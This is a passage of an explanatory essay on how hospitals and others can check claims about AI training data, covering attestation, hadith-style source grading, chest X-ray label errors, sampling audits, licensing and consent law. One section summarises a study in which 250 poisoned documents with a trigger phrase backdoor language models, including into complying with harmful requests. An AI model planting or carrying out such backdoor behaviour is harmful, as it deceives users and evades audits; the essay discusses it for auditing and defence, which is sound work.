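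This also suggests an answer to the eavesdropper objection. Some philosophers think speakers stake their reputations on what they tell others, and that a hearer who sees this gains ordinary evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Evelyn can also see that the speaker's reputation is at stake, so her belief is as well supported as yours. A second hospital could likewise draw some confidence from the firm having exposed itself to a lawsuit from the first.

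How much confidence depends on the odds. For a firm that cares only about money, lying is a bad bet if:

gain from lying < chance of discovery × chance of proving who said it × penalty

Suppose a false claim about labels would earn the firm $2 million, the penalty is $10 million, and half of such lies are discovered. If the claim appears in an unsigned brochure and the firm can disown it three times out of four, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $1.25 million, so lying is profitable. If the claim is signed, the firm can almost never disown it, and the expected penalty rises to about $5 million. But if only one lie in ten is discovered, the expected penalty is at most $1 million even with a signature. A signature therefore deters lying only if somebody is likely to check the labels and the firm will still exist and be able to pay.

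The threat of a penalty also does less to prevent honest mistakes than lies. Suppose that, of every ten false statements, four are lies and six are mistakes. If the firm replaced every lie with the truth, its reliability would rise from 90% to 94%. To improve further, it would have to read X-rays more accurately, although the prospect of paying for mistakes might give it a reason to try.

A firm could also respond by saying less. Hinchman notes that speakers can avoid accountability by hinting at what they would otherwise have to tell the hearer. "Experienced staff prepared the labels" may leave a buyer with the same impression as "the labels are correct", but it would be much harder to prove false. A hospital that wants the benefit of a signature should therefore insist on a claim specific enough to be proved false.

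### Speakers and instruments

Build platforms, signing cameras and attesting programs produce many attestations automatically, so nobody is telling the hospital anything when they do. Such a report looks more like a thermometer reading than testimony.

Ernest Sosa holds that people can trust an instrument's readings if it delivers them reliably under the right conditions. Sanford Goldberg emphasizes that a speaker is a knower, whose beliefs people can judge as careless or well founded, whereas they can judge a clock only on its accuracy. Carter and Nickel add that people gain knowledge from instruments that display their results in plain language, without needing to suppose that the instruments know anything.

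More capable machines make this less clear. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that scholars dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate. They set that dispute aside and ask whether a system's outputs reliably track the truth. There is less to dispute about a program that hashes files and signs the result, and it is natural to treat it as an instrument.

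Hospitals don't usually test attesting devices themselves. They trust a camera or processor because its maker, and perhaps an outside laboratory, vouches for it. An automated attestation therefore seems to be a reading backed by the testimony of the people who built and endorsed the device.

That description fits the failures of real devices. When Nikon's camera signed an AI-generated picture of a pug, the camera had no intention to deceive anyone, and blaming it would make no sense. Nikon had vouched for the camera by issuing a certificate, and it withdrew its word by revoking that certificate. Similarly, Intel and AMD never promised that their secure processors would withstand attacks by people with physical access, so a hospital that relies on a report from a processor in the firm's own office has no assurance from the maker.

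The description has two weaknesses. First, testimony isn't the only possible backing for an attesting program, because test runs with known violations would give a verifier direct evidence about it. Second, Sosa argues that instruments can't ultimately depend on testimony, because people use language as an instrument for learning what others think.

The other weakness is that a maker vouches for a design, while the hospital receives a report from one particular machine. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined someone who reaches into a box of thermometers and happens to pull out the only one that works. It correctly reads 98°F, but the broken ones would read 98°F whatever the temperature, so Goldman thinks the person doesn't learn their temperature from it. A hospital is in the same position if it accepts any report with a valid processor signature when some processors' keys have leaked. The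 report may come from a sound machine, but a compromised one could have produced an identical report, so the hospital needs evidence about the particular machine that sent it.

Many reports also mix measurements with testimony. A dataset name that the firm typed into AIBoMGen is still the firm's claim, and the platform passes it on as Ian passed on the provider's instructions.

### Grading the chain, the narrators and the content

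Muslim scholars faced a similar problem of long chains more than a thousand years ago. After the Prophet Muhammad's death in 632, reports of his words and actions, known as hadith, passed from person to person, and some people misremembered or invented them. Scholars therefore developed separate ways of judging a report's chain of transmission, its transmitters and its content.

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes the system and adapts it to AI. A report had to come with its *isnād*, the full list of people who had passed it on, and a gap in the list lowered the report's grade. Biographical scholars graded each narrator on integrity (not lying) and precision (not making mistakes). Grades could vary by subject, so a narrator might be rated precise in law but unreliable in history. Finally, scholars examined the content, because a report with a sound *isnād* could still have a hidden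 defect.

A signed record of the X-ray labels can show who handled each label and in what order, but it doesn't measure the radiologist's accuracy or the data broker's honesty. Separate grades for each subject would also suit the firm, since it may be excellent at keeping track of files and poor at reading X-rays.

The chain took the grade of its weakest narrator. This rule guards well against one bad link, but it overrates long chains. If ten people each alter 5% of the reports they receive, every link is 95% reliable, yet only about 60% of the reports get through unaltered. Raja acknowledges part of this problem and suggests lowering a claim's grade further when it passes through the same lossy step twice.

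Separate chains of narrators could raise a report's grade if they were independent. Scholars looked for a pivot, a single narrator through whom seemingly separate chains all passed, and took one as a sign that the chains were less independent. By that standard, ten signed copies of one radiologist's label count as one report.

Jonathan Brown, whose book *Hadith* is a standard academic account in English, has argued that the steps were less separate in practice than in theory, because early critics did judge content but often recorded their objections as faults in the chain. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that people had later extended many chains back to earlier and more respected authorities. Signatures would have helped with this, because nobody could have added a famous name a century later if each narrator had signed and timestamped the report on receiving it. Hadith scholars graded narrators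 but had no secure way to record a chain. The X-ray firm's hospital has roughly the opposite problem, since its record is secure but it has little basis for grading the people who signed.

Raja tested the adapted system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. The "narrators" were programs that extracted and rewrote the text. Raja deliberately corrupted between 1% and 18% of the claims passing through each of four programs. The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that passed through a program it had graded as unacceptable, and none of the claims it released was corrupted. But it released no more than 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison, because its content checker couldn't judge most ordinary prose. A system that releases so few claims can easily avoid errors, so the result doesn't establish that grading narrators works better than simpler methods.

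The system also graded three of the four programs correctly but never graded the worst one, which corrupted 18% of its claims. Raja explains that too few of that program's claims appeared in the data used for grading. This is a little puzzling, since the paper also describes assigning programs to claims at random with equal probability. Still, anyone who keeps such grades could have the same problem. If a clinic supplied only 30 of the firm's 100,000 images, it could have a terrible error rate that an audit of a few hundred labels would not reveal.

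Raja's rules treat a contradiction in a claim with an excellent chain as the most valuable case for a human expert to review, because either the trusted source is wrong or something everyone had accepted is. For the hospital, such a case would be an image that is labeled "normal" but shows a white patch across the lower left lung, with an unbroken chain of valid signatures that starts with a respected radiologist.

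## Whether the data are labelled correctly

A hospital that finds a "normal" label on an image with a white patch in the lung will want to know how many other labels are wrong, but it can't learn this from the signatures. Suppose the X-ray firm swaps the "pneumonia" and "normal" labels throughout the dataset, then hashes each image with its new label, signs the root and gets a timestamp. Every later check passes. An auditor who asks for image 4,017 receives the right image, the wrong label and 17 hashes that lead correctly to the signed root.

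The firm's test results could still look good if the labels on its test images were swapped in the same way. A model with 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity against reversed labels has a true sensitivity and specificity of 6%, so it would miss 94 of every 100 patients with pneumonia.

A radiologist who looked at ten of the images would notice a complete swap. The faults in real datasets are harder to spot. A label can be wrong, because the image has a clear answer and the label contradicts it. It can be disputed, because competent radiologists disagree about the image. It can also be true but a poor stand-in for what the hospital cares about. Re-reading the image can correct a wrong label. If the label is disputed, re-reading may only add another opinion, and if the label is true, re-reading will confirm it even when it is a poor stand-in.

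### Labels that software took from reports

Radiologists' time is expensive, so the labels in large public X-ray datasets mostly came from reports that radiologists had already written while treating patients. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert contains 224,316 from Stanford. For both, a program produced the labels by searching the reports for 14 common findings.

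Such programs have trouble with negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labeled the image "pneumonia".

They asked two radiologists to accept or reject the labels of 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. The two figures in each cell show how often each radiologist accepted the label:

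| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Each figure comes from only 20 images, and because each label has the same number of images, the average isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. Still, the pneumonia figures are too poor for sampling error to explain. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologists on 64 of them. The software had usually misread the report.

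An earlier audit found similar problems in ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, examined 50 images for each label. Of those labeled "pneumonia", 60% could plausibly show it under the most lenient reading, and 50% did under a rule closer to clinical practice. Most images labeled "emphysema" showed air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), not the lung disease.

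Label errors are common outside medicine too, though usually at lower rates. Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Correcting the errors didn't change how models ranked on these tests, but they warn that such errors could mislead developers about which model works best in practice.

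### What the reports leave out

Better software would fix the misread negations, but it can't extract a finding that the report never mentions. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, compared MIMIC-CXR's labels with radiologists' own readings of the images. The radiologists confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the dataset's labels recorded it in only 14 of them. Of the other 1,066 reports, 55 denied an enlarged heart and 1,011 didn't mention one. A doctor looking for an infection may see no reason to note a heart that has been large for years, and a developer who treats the omission as a "no" then gets a wrong label.

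Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues also found an enlarged heart in nearly half of the images labeled "No Finding". That figure doesn't apply to all of MIMIC-CXR, because half of the studies in their matched sample had an enlarged heart. Positive labels were more accurate. Of the 16 that recorded an enlarged heart, 14 were right, which fits the 80% and 95% acceptance rates that Rafferty and Rajan found for the same label. A hospital that checked only positive labels would therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy of the dataset's labels.

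Checking labels against reports also can't catch findings that the reports omit. *Learning to diagnose common thorax diseases on chest radiographs from radiology reports* describes a Vietnamese dataset whose makers inspected a random 5% of the data, corrected any errors and repeated this with new samples until they found none. They looked for unsuitable images and for labels that didn't match the report, so they could catch a misread negation but would have missed an enlarged heart that the report didn't mention.

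Reports can also contain more than the image shows. In a review of 1,000 chest X-ray studies, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found 194 where reviewers reading the report marked it as abnormal but reviewers reading the image saw nothing wrong.

### When radiologists disagree

We can't simply assume that the image readers are right and the reports wrong. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label 650 studies from Cambridge hospitals, reading the images without the reports and the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, 59% of the findings that were positive on the image were negative in the report labels, and 40% of those positive in the report labels were negative on the image.

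The doctor who writes a report usually knows the patient's history, but the image readers in this study did not. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) also lists access to that history as a reason for such disagreements. A pale area on an X-ray could be infection, fluid or blood, and a doctor who knows the patient has a fever can reasonably write a more specific finding than the image alone supports.

Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two readers would reach by chance:

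κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 10% of images "pneumonia" and agree on 90% of all images. If they guessed independently at those rates, they would agree on 82%, because both would usually say "normal". Their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

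The two image readers' agreement on the four most common conditions, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, ranged from 0.15 for partial lung collapse to 0.67 for fluid around the lung. When the same people labeled reports, their agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, and was highest for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. Yet the report labels for consolidation agreed with the settled image labels at only about 0.22. Two people who read the same sentence will tend to give the same label whether or not the sentence fits the picture. If the X-ray firm advertises that its reviewers nearly always agreed, the hospital should ask whether they were labeling images or reports.

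The choice of labels can even affect which product looks best. When Fytas and colleagues ranked one group of models for partial lung collapse, the ranking by image labels was nearly unrelated to the ranking by report labels.

The firm can't remove a genuine dispute, but it can avoid hiding it. According to *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, three radiologists independently labeled each training image in VinDr-CXR, another Vietnamese dataset, and the labels of its test images represent a consensus of five. The X-ray firm could hash every reading along with the label it finally chose:

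entry = H(image, reading 1, reading 2, reading 3, final label)

The hospital could then count how often the readers disagreed, and the firm couldn't quietly drop a dissenting reading later. Rafferty and Rajan similarly recommend keeping "uncertain" as a label instead of requiring a yes or no for every finding.

### True labels that measure the wrong thing

In ChestX-ray14, Oakden-Rayner accepted 90% of the "pneumothorax" labels, the second-highest rate for any condition. But 80% of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat a pneumothorax, and in many of those images the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among images without a drain, he accepted only 60% of the labels.

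A model trained on these images could score well by learning to recognize drains. But a hospital wants to find untreated patients, who don't have drains. An auditor who checks only whether each label is right could miss this problem, because it appears when somebody looks at many images with the same label and notices what else they share.

The firm's "pneumonia" label could mean that a radiologist suspected pneumonia, that a doctor prescribed antibiotics or that a laboratory found bacteria that cause it. These three records could disagree for the same patient even if each is accurate, so a signed claim that "the labels are correct" should state what the label means.

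### Harmful documents on an accurate list

Someone may also plant harmful material on purpose, for example by editing a web page just before a publisher copies and hashes it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this material an attacker needs. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

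Models of every size trained on 250 poisoned documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

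Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly mild harm, because they could measure it during training. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behavior. The study covers language models, so it doesn't establish that 250 altered X-rays could plant a similar fault in the firm's model.

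A complete and accurate training record would list all 250 documents with matching hashes, without showing that they are harmful. Ordinary performance tests would probably miss the problem too, since the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears in its input.

Developers also screen training data for harmful content, but the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that harmless-looking data can carry unwanted traits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass such screening and still make a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective in small models.

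### Relabeling a random sample

Hashes can't find a wrong label, but they make it much harder for the firm to cheat when people look for one. An audit of the X-ray labels could go as follows:

1. The firm signs and timestamps the root of its tree and the number of entries, 100,000.
2. The auditor then draws 300 random numbers between 1 and 100,000.
3. The firm hands over the images and labels at those positions, each with its 17 neighboring hashes. The auditor counts any image the firm can't produce as an error.
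4. Radiologists read the images without seeing the firm's labels.
5. The auditor compares the two sets of labels.

The firm has to sign before it learns the numbers, because otherwise it could correct those 300 labels and leave the rest alone. If it could choose the images itself, it would choose easy ones. Once it has signed, changing a label changes the root, so the result applies to the listed dataset and not to a cleaner one prepared for the auditor. If the firm also has a sound training record with the same hashes, the result applies to the data the model learned from.

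If the radiologists find no errors in a sample of 300 images, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the error rate in the full dataset is below about 1%. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, a sample of that size would contain at least one wrong label about 95% of the time, the same odds as in the chip inspections. For a sample of *n* images without errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, and it hardly depends on whether the full dataset has 100,000 images or 10 million.

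| Wrong labels among 300 | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

A limit of 1% still allows nearly 1,000 wrong labels in the firm's dataset, but it would be a good result by the standards of published data. If 40% of the labels were wrong, as Oakden-Rayner found for "pneumonia" even under his generous rule, checking ten images would reveal at least one error more than 99% of the time.

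The auditor needs to sample rare conditions separately. If only 5% of the images are labelled "pneumonia", a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and 15 correct labels show only that the error rate among images with that label is below about 18%. The firm could commit to its "pneumonia" and "normal" images as two separate lists, so that the auditor can draw 300 from each.

As with restarted training runs, the firm must not be able to repeat the audit until it passes by luck. Recording each audit in a public log before the draw would expose the failed attempts.

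### What the relabeling can miss

The calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a radiologist twice judged the labels of 200 images from the National Institutes of Health and reached the same verdict on 92%. The paper reports 56% agreement for images from CheXpert, but its totals rule out a figure that low.

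If auditors overlook half of the wrong labels they see, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. Auditors can also object to correct labels. If a radiologist disagrees with correct labels on even 2% of images, the chance of no disagreements in 300 images is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A hospital told of a perfect score should therefore ask whether the radiologists read the images without seeing the firm's labels, and who decided which disagreements counted as errors.

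The measured error rate depends on how the auditor counts disputed images. The two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's audit disagreed on about 20% of the images, or 60 in a sample of 300. If auditors find no clear errors in such a sample but can't agree on 60 images, the firm could claim an error rate below 1%, and a critic could claim 20%. The auditor should publish both counts. A laboratory test or a later scan could settle some of these disputes, but another look at the same X-ray probably wouldn't.

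Random sampling is least effective at finding a few planted faults. If 250 of the firm's 100,000 images were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would have about a 53% chance of including at least one, and the radiologists would still have to recognize it. With ten poisoned images, the chance falls to 3%.

The odds are far worse for large language models. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues would have trained on about 155 million documents. A sample of 300 would include one of the 250 poisoned documents in about one audit out of 2,000, and an auditor would need to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance of finding one. But if somebody discovers a poisoned document another way, the developer can search the committed list for its hash and find every model whose training record includes an exact copy.

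## Whether the data were licensed and consent was valid

The X-ray firm could get every label right and still have had no permission to use some of the images. Permission can be a license from whoever owns the rights in a file, such as an archive or a publisher, or consent from the person the file is about, in this case the patient. An auditor can't find either by examining the file.

### Two identical copies

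A short proof shows why. Suppose one firm buys a copy of a file, and another firm downloads an identical copy from a pirate site. Call the copies *x* and *y*. Any program *f* that reads only the bytes must give the same answer for both:

if *x* = *y*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*)

But the owner licensed *x* and not *y*, so whatever *f* outputs for "did the owner license this copy?" is wrong for one of them. This is true whether *f* is a simple hash or the most capable AI model in the world. Labels are different, because a radiologist who looks at image 4,017 may be able to see that "pneumonia" is wrong.

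Hiding each buyer's name in the copy that buyer receives would not get around the proof. The name would show the seller who had leaked a copy that appeared on a pirate site, but anyone who downloaded that copy would get the hidden name too, so the buyer's copy and the pirated one would still be identical. A license agreement stored inside the file has the same weakness.

The proof rules out only evidence computed from the file itself. An archive could sign a separate license allowing the X-ray firm to train on the file with hash *h* until 2030. A competitor with the same file would have the same hash but no license. The hospital would still have to find out whether the archive had the right to grant the license.

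### Purchased and pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors brought in 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to distinguish between copies of the same books. According to its *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying printed books, eventually millions of them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic acquired some titles both ways, including Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, of which it had three pirated copies and at least one scan of a purchased copy.

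On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup decided which of these copies were fair use, copying that US law allows without the owner's permission.

| Copies | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made to train particular models | Yes | Training put the books to a very different use, and the authors didn't claim that users received infringing text |
| Scans of purchased books | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy, and Anthropic didn't share it outside the company |
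| Pirated copies kept in a permanent library | No | They took the place of copies that Anthropic could have bought |

Buying a book later did not cancel Anthropic's liability for having pirated it, though it could affect the damages.

The case illustrates the proof but isn't an exact instance of it, because the scans of purchased books had different bytes from the pirated e-books. Comparing hashes would have shown that the files differed, but not which ones Anthropic had paid for. Before training, Anthropic also removed material such as page numbers and converted the remaining text into number sequences. After that, copies of one novel from two sources could be nearly the same, so a training record that begins at this stage would reveal little about their origin.

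Even a complete training record would have left out much of what the case against Anthropic was about. Anthropic kept pirated books that it had decided not to train on, and the court excused the training but not the pirated library. A firm could therefore prove exactly which files it trained on and still be liable for how it got its files.

Anthropic settled before trial. On July 20, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion payment for 482,460 listed books (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*). That is about $3,000 per book before costs and fees, or four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The settlement covers Anthropic's past copying of these books as AI inputs, but not what its models produce or anything it did on or after August 25, 2025. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*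 notes that the deal sets no precedent for other companies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

The settlement also shows how hard it can be to find out who could have licensed a book. A book qualified only if somebody had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, and the text alone doesn't show whether that happened. The administrator sent notices to almost 595,000 possible rights holders. Many books have more than one rights holder, and for some the split between author and publisher depends on their contract. A court-appointed official settles disputes that the claimants can't resolve themselves.

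### What valid consent requires

The X-ray firm claims that its patients consented. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so a firm can sometimes use the data without it. If a firm relies on consent, *Article 7 Conditions for consent* requires it to be able to show that the person agreed. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time.

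A signed contract may not be enough to prove consent. The phone company Orange România had contracts stating that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. But according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company had ticked the consent box itself before customers signed. SCL's *CJEU* explains that, under the court's 2020 ruling in *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP*, a box ticked this way didn't establish that customers had actively agreed. According to Deceptive Design's *ANSPDCP v Orange România SA*, such a contract also doesn't demonstrate consent if it is misleading or if customers have to fill in an extra form to refuse.

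Hashing and timestamping these contracts on the day of signing would not have exposed the problem.

Suppose a patient signs a consent form at a clinic on March 1. The clinic scans and timestamps the form, and the X-ray firm lists its hash next to that of the patient's image. The record can show that this form existed on March 1 with these words and this signature. It supports some parts of valid consent better than others:

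| Requirement | What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The form named the firm and its purpose | Whether the patient read and understood it |
| Specific | The exact wording of the purpose | Whether "medical research" includes a product for sale |
| Freely given | The form stated that treatment didn't depend on signing | Whether the patient felt able to refuse |
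| Unambiguous | Somebody ticked the box and signed | Whether that person was the patient |
| Not withdrawn | The form's date | Whether the patient has changed their mind since |

The record can disprove consent more easily than it can prove it. Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* explains that people must know at least who will control their data and for what purposes. A form that mentions only "partners of the clinic" fails this test, and the hospital can see that without speaking to any patients. But even perfect wording wouldn't show the hospital what the patient understood.

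Pressure is even harder to see in a document. Under European Data Protection Board guidance quoted in a post by barnoldlaw (2020), consent is invalid if inappropriate pressure keeps a person from exercising free will. A patient who is short of breath and waiting for a scan may sign whatever the receptionist hands over. That form would look the same as one signed by someone who had thought about it at home for a week.

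If a patient can't sign for themselves, such as a four-year-old whose form reads "M. Jones, mother", the firm needs evidence that M. Jones is the child's mother and has the authority to decide. The firm also can't replace the patients' consent with a contract in which the clinic promises that it "obtained all necessary consents", because that is the clinic's statement about what other people agreed to. The hospital would still need to know how the clinic found out that they had agreed.

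### Consent that ends

A signature stays valid after the consent it records has ended. If the patient withdraws on June 1, the form from March 1 will still pass every signature check. As with Nikon's revoked certificates, the hospital needs a current list of withdrawals as well as the original form.

The date of a training run matters because gdpr-info.eu's *Art. 7 GDPR* states that withdrawing consent doesn't affect the lawfulness of processing that took place before the withdrawal. If the firm trained its model in April, the patient's later withdrawal doesn't make that training unlawful. But if the firm relied on the same consent to train a new version in July, it had no consent for that run. A timestamped training record can show which images went into each run and when, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the firm may keep using the April model.

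The firm must be able to demonstrate consent for as long as it processes the data, according to Aphaia's *EDPB published GDPR consent guidelines* (2020), a consultancy's summary of the Board's guidance. The guidance also recommends asking people for consent again from time to time. If each patient had supplied one image and 1% of patients withdrew consent each year, about 1,000 of the firm's 100,000 images would lack consent after a year.

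### If patients signed for themselves

A defender of attestation could reply that the clinic's scanned form is simply a poor record. Patients could instead have digital credentials on their phones, issued by a public authority that had confirmed their identities. A patient would use a secret key on the phone to sign a statement such as "this firm may use the image with hash *h* to train a pneumonia model for sale". To withdraw consent, the patient would sign a second statement, and a public list would show that the first no longer applied.

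This would close several gaps:

- The firm couldn't tick the box for the patient, as Orange România did, unless it controlled the patient's phone or key.
- The permission would cover a particular image and a stated purpose, so the firm couldn't easily stretch it.
- The hospital could check whether the consent still stood on the day of each training run.
- A court or registry could issue a credential showing that M. Jones may decide for her child.

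The credentials would do little to show that patients understood the request or agreed without pressure. People often tap "agree" on a phone without reading, and a relative or receptionist can tell a patient what to tap. The firm could also design the request so that refusing took six screens and agreeing took one. The signatures would cover only images from patients who had a credential, which may exclude old archives and patients who have died.

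To investigate the remaining gaps, the hospital could have an independent auditor draw 300 patients at random, as in the audit of labels, and ask what they had agreed to and whether they had felt free to refuse. The answers would be weaker evidence than a second reading of an X-ray, because people forget forms they signed years ago. Some patients might also object to a stranger contacting them about their scan. But if 60 of the 300 said they had thought the form was about their treatment, the hospital would have evidence of misunderstanding that the hashes could not provide.

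### License labels and rights records

Developers who use public datasets usually rely on the license shown on the hosting site. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found these labels unreliable. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that found no license listed for more than 70% of datasets on popular sites. The initiative also reported that more than half of the listed licenses were wrong. For example, a label might allow commercial use when the dataset's creator had allowed only research. These rates are a few years old, but the paper still cited the first one in November 2026.

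Even a correct license label doesn't establish that the data were validly licensed. Someone can collect 10,000 photographs from the web and release the collection under a permissive license without owning any of the photographs. The license would genuinely come from the collector, but the collector had no right to grant permission for the photographs.

Standard formats can at least make license information easier to find and compare. Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, has a field for the license. Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that Nierbeck and Goodyear describe, has a dataset record that covers origin, chain of custody and licensing. A separate record for a trained model links to the records of its training datasets and gives the amount of text used from each. The developer marks this list of datasets as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed".

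Nierbeck and Goodyear state that Sourcelume "does not decide whether anyone's licensing claims are true". They argue that publishing claims in a shared format lets other people check them. For example, a program can detect when two developers list different licenses for the same dataset, and an archive can search for its own name. But if all the developers copy the same mistake from a hosting site, their records will match and comparing them won't reveal it. The developer also enters the word "complete", which is an exclusivity claim and needs the same support as any other.

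### What developers have to disclose

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to publish some of this information. The law probably wouldn't cover the X-ray firm's model, which only sorts images into two groups. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must cover in a "high-level summary", including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies retroactively to systems released since 2022.

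The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, asks developers to name their main public datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most content. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later.

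Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such duties with what people want to learn from them. They distinguish several levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data, such as its size, sources and processing |
| 1b | A description of how the developer got the data, including licenses, contracts and consent |
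| 2a | A yes or no when somebody asks whether a particular item is in the data |
| 2b | Part of the data |
| 2c | All of the data |

A patient who wants to know whether a firm used her scan needs level 2a, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires it. An illustrator reading a California summary is in a similar position. Popular AI notes that the summary may give a source's name and the years of collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

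Outsiders also can't check most claims about how a developer got its data. Membership inference may give some evidence that a model trained on an image, but Shen and colleagues write that it is impossible to tell from querying a model whether anyone consented. They add that level 1b is difficult to verify without the entire dataset. The identical-copies argument implies that even the entire dataset wouldn't be enough. A regulator with all 100,000 X-rays would still need to see the contracts and consent forms and talk to some of the people who signed them.

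The first summaries under AB 2013 show how little a developer can disclose and still comply. Google says in its summary that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". That wording covers both books Google licensed and books it copied because it considers the copying fair use, and a reader can't tell which are which. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three they examined, but found that none was specific enough to guarantee protection of copyright or personal data.

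Developers also have a financial reason to be vague. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through a law that caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a developer that listed a pirated library could face claims like those in *Bartz*, which settled for about $3,000 per book. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally choose not to comply. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, gives developers a stronger reason to comply.

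Food labels show that enforcement of disclosure rules can be weak. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that the labels on 48% of products were wrong about vitamin A and C content. Both US agencies in charge of food labels later stopped checking by random sampling, according to Shen and colleagues. Consent is harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure.

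### xAI's challenge to the California law

According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

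On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that he also found the trade-secret claim too general, because xAI hadn't shown it had any unique datasets or processes that disclosure would destroy.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling may leave the constitutional questions open.

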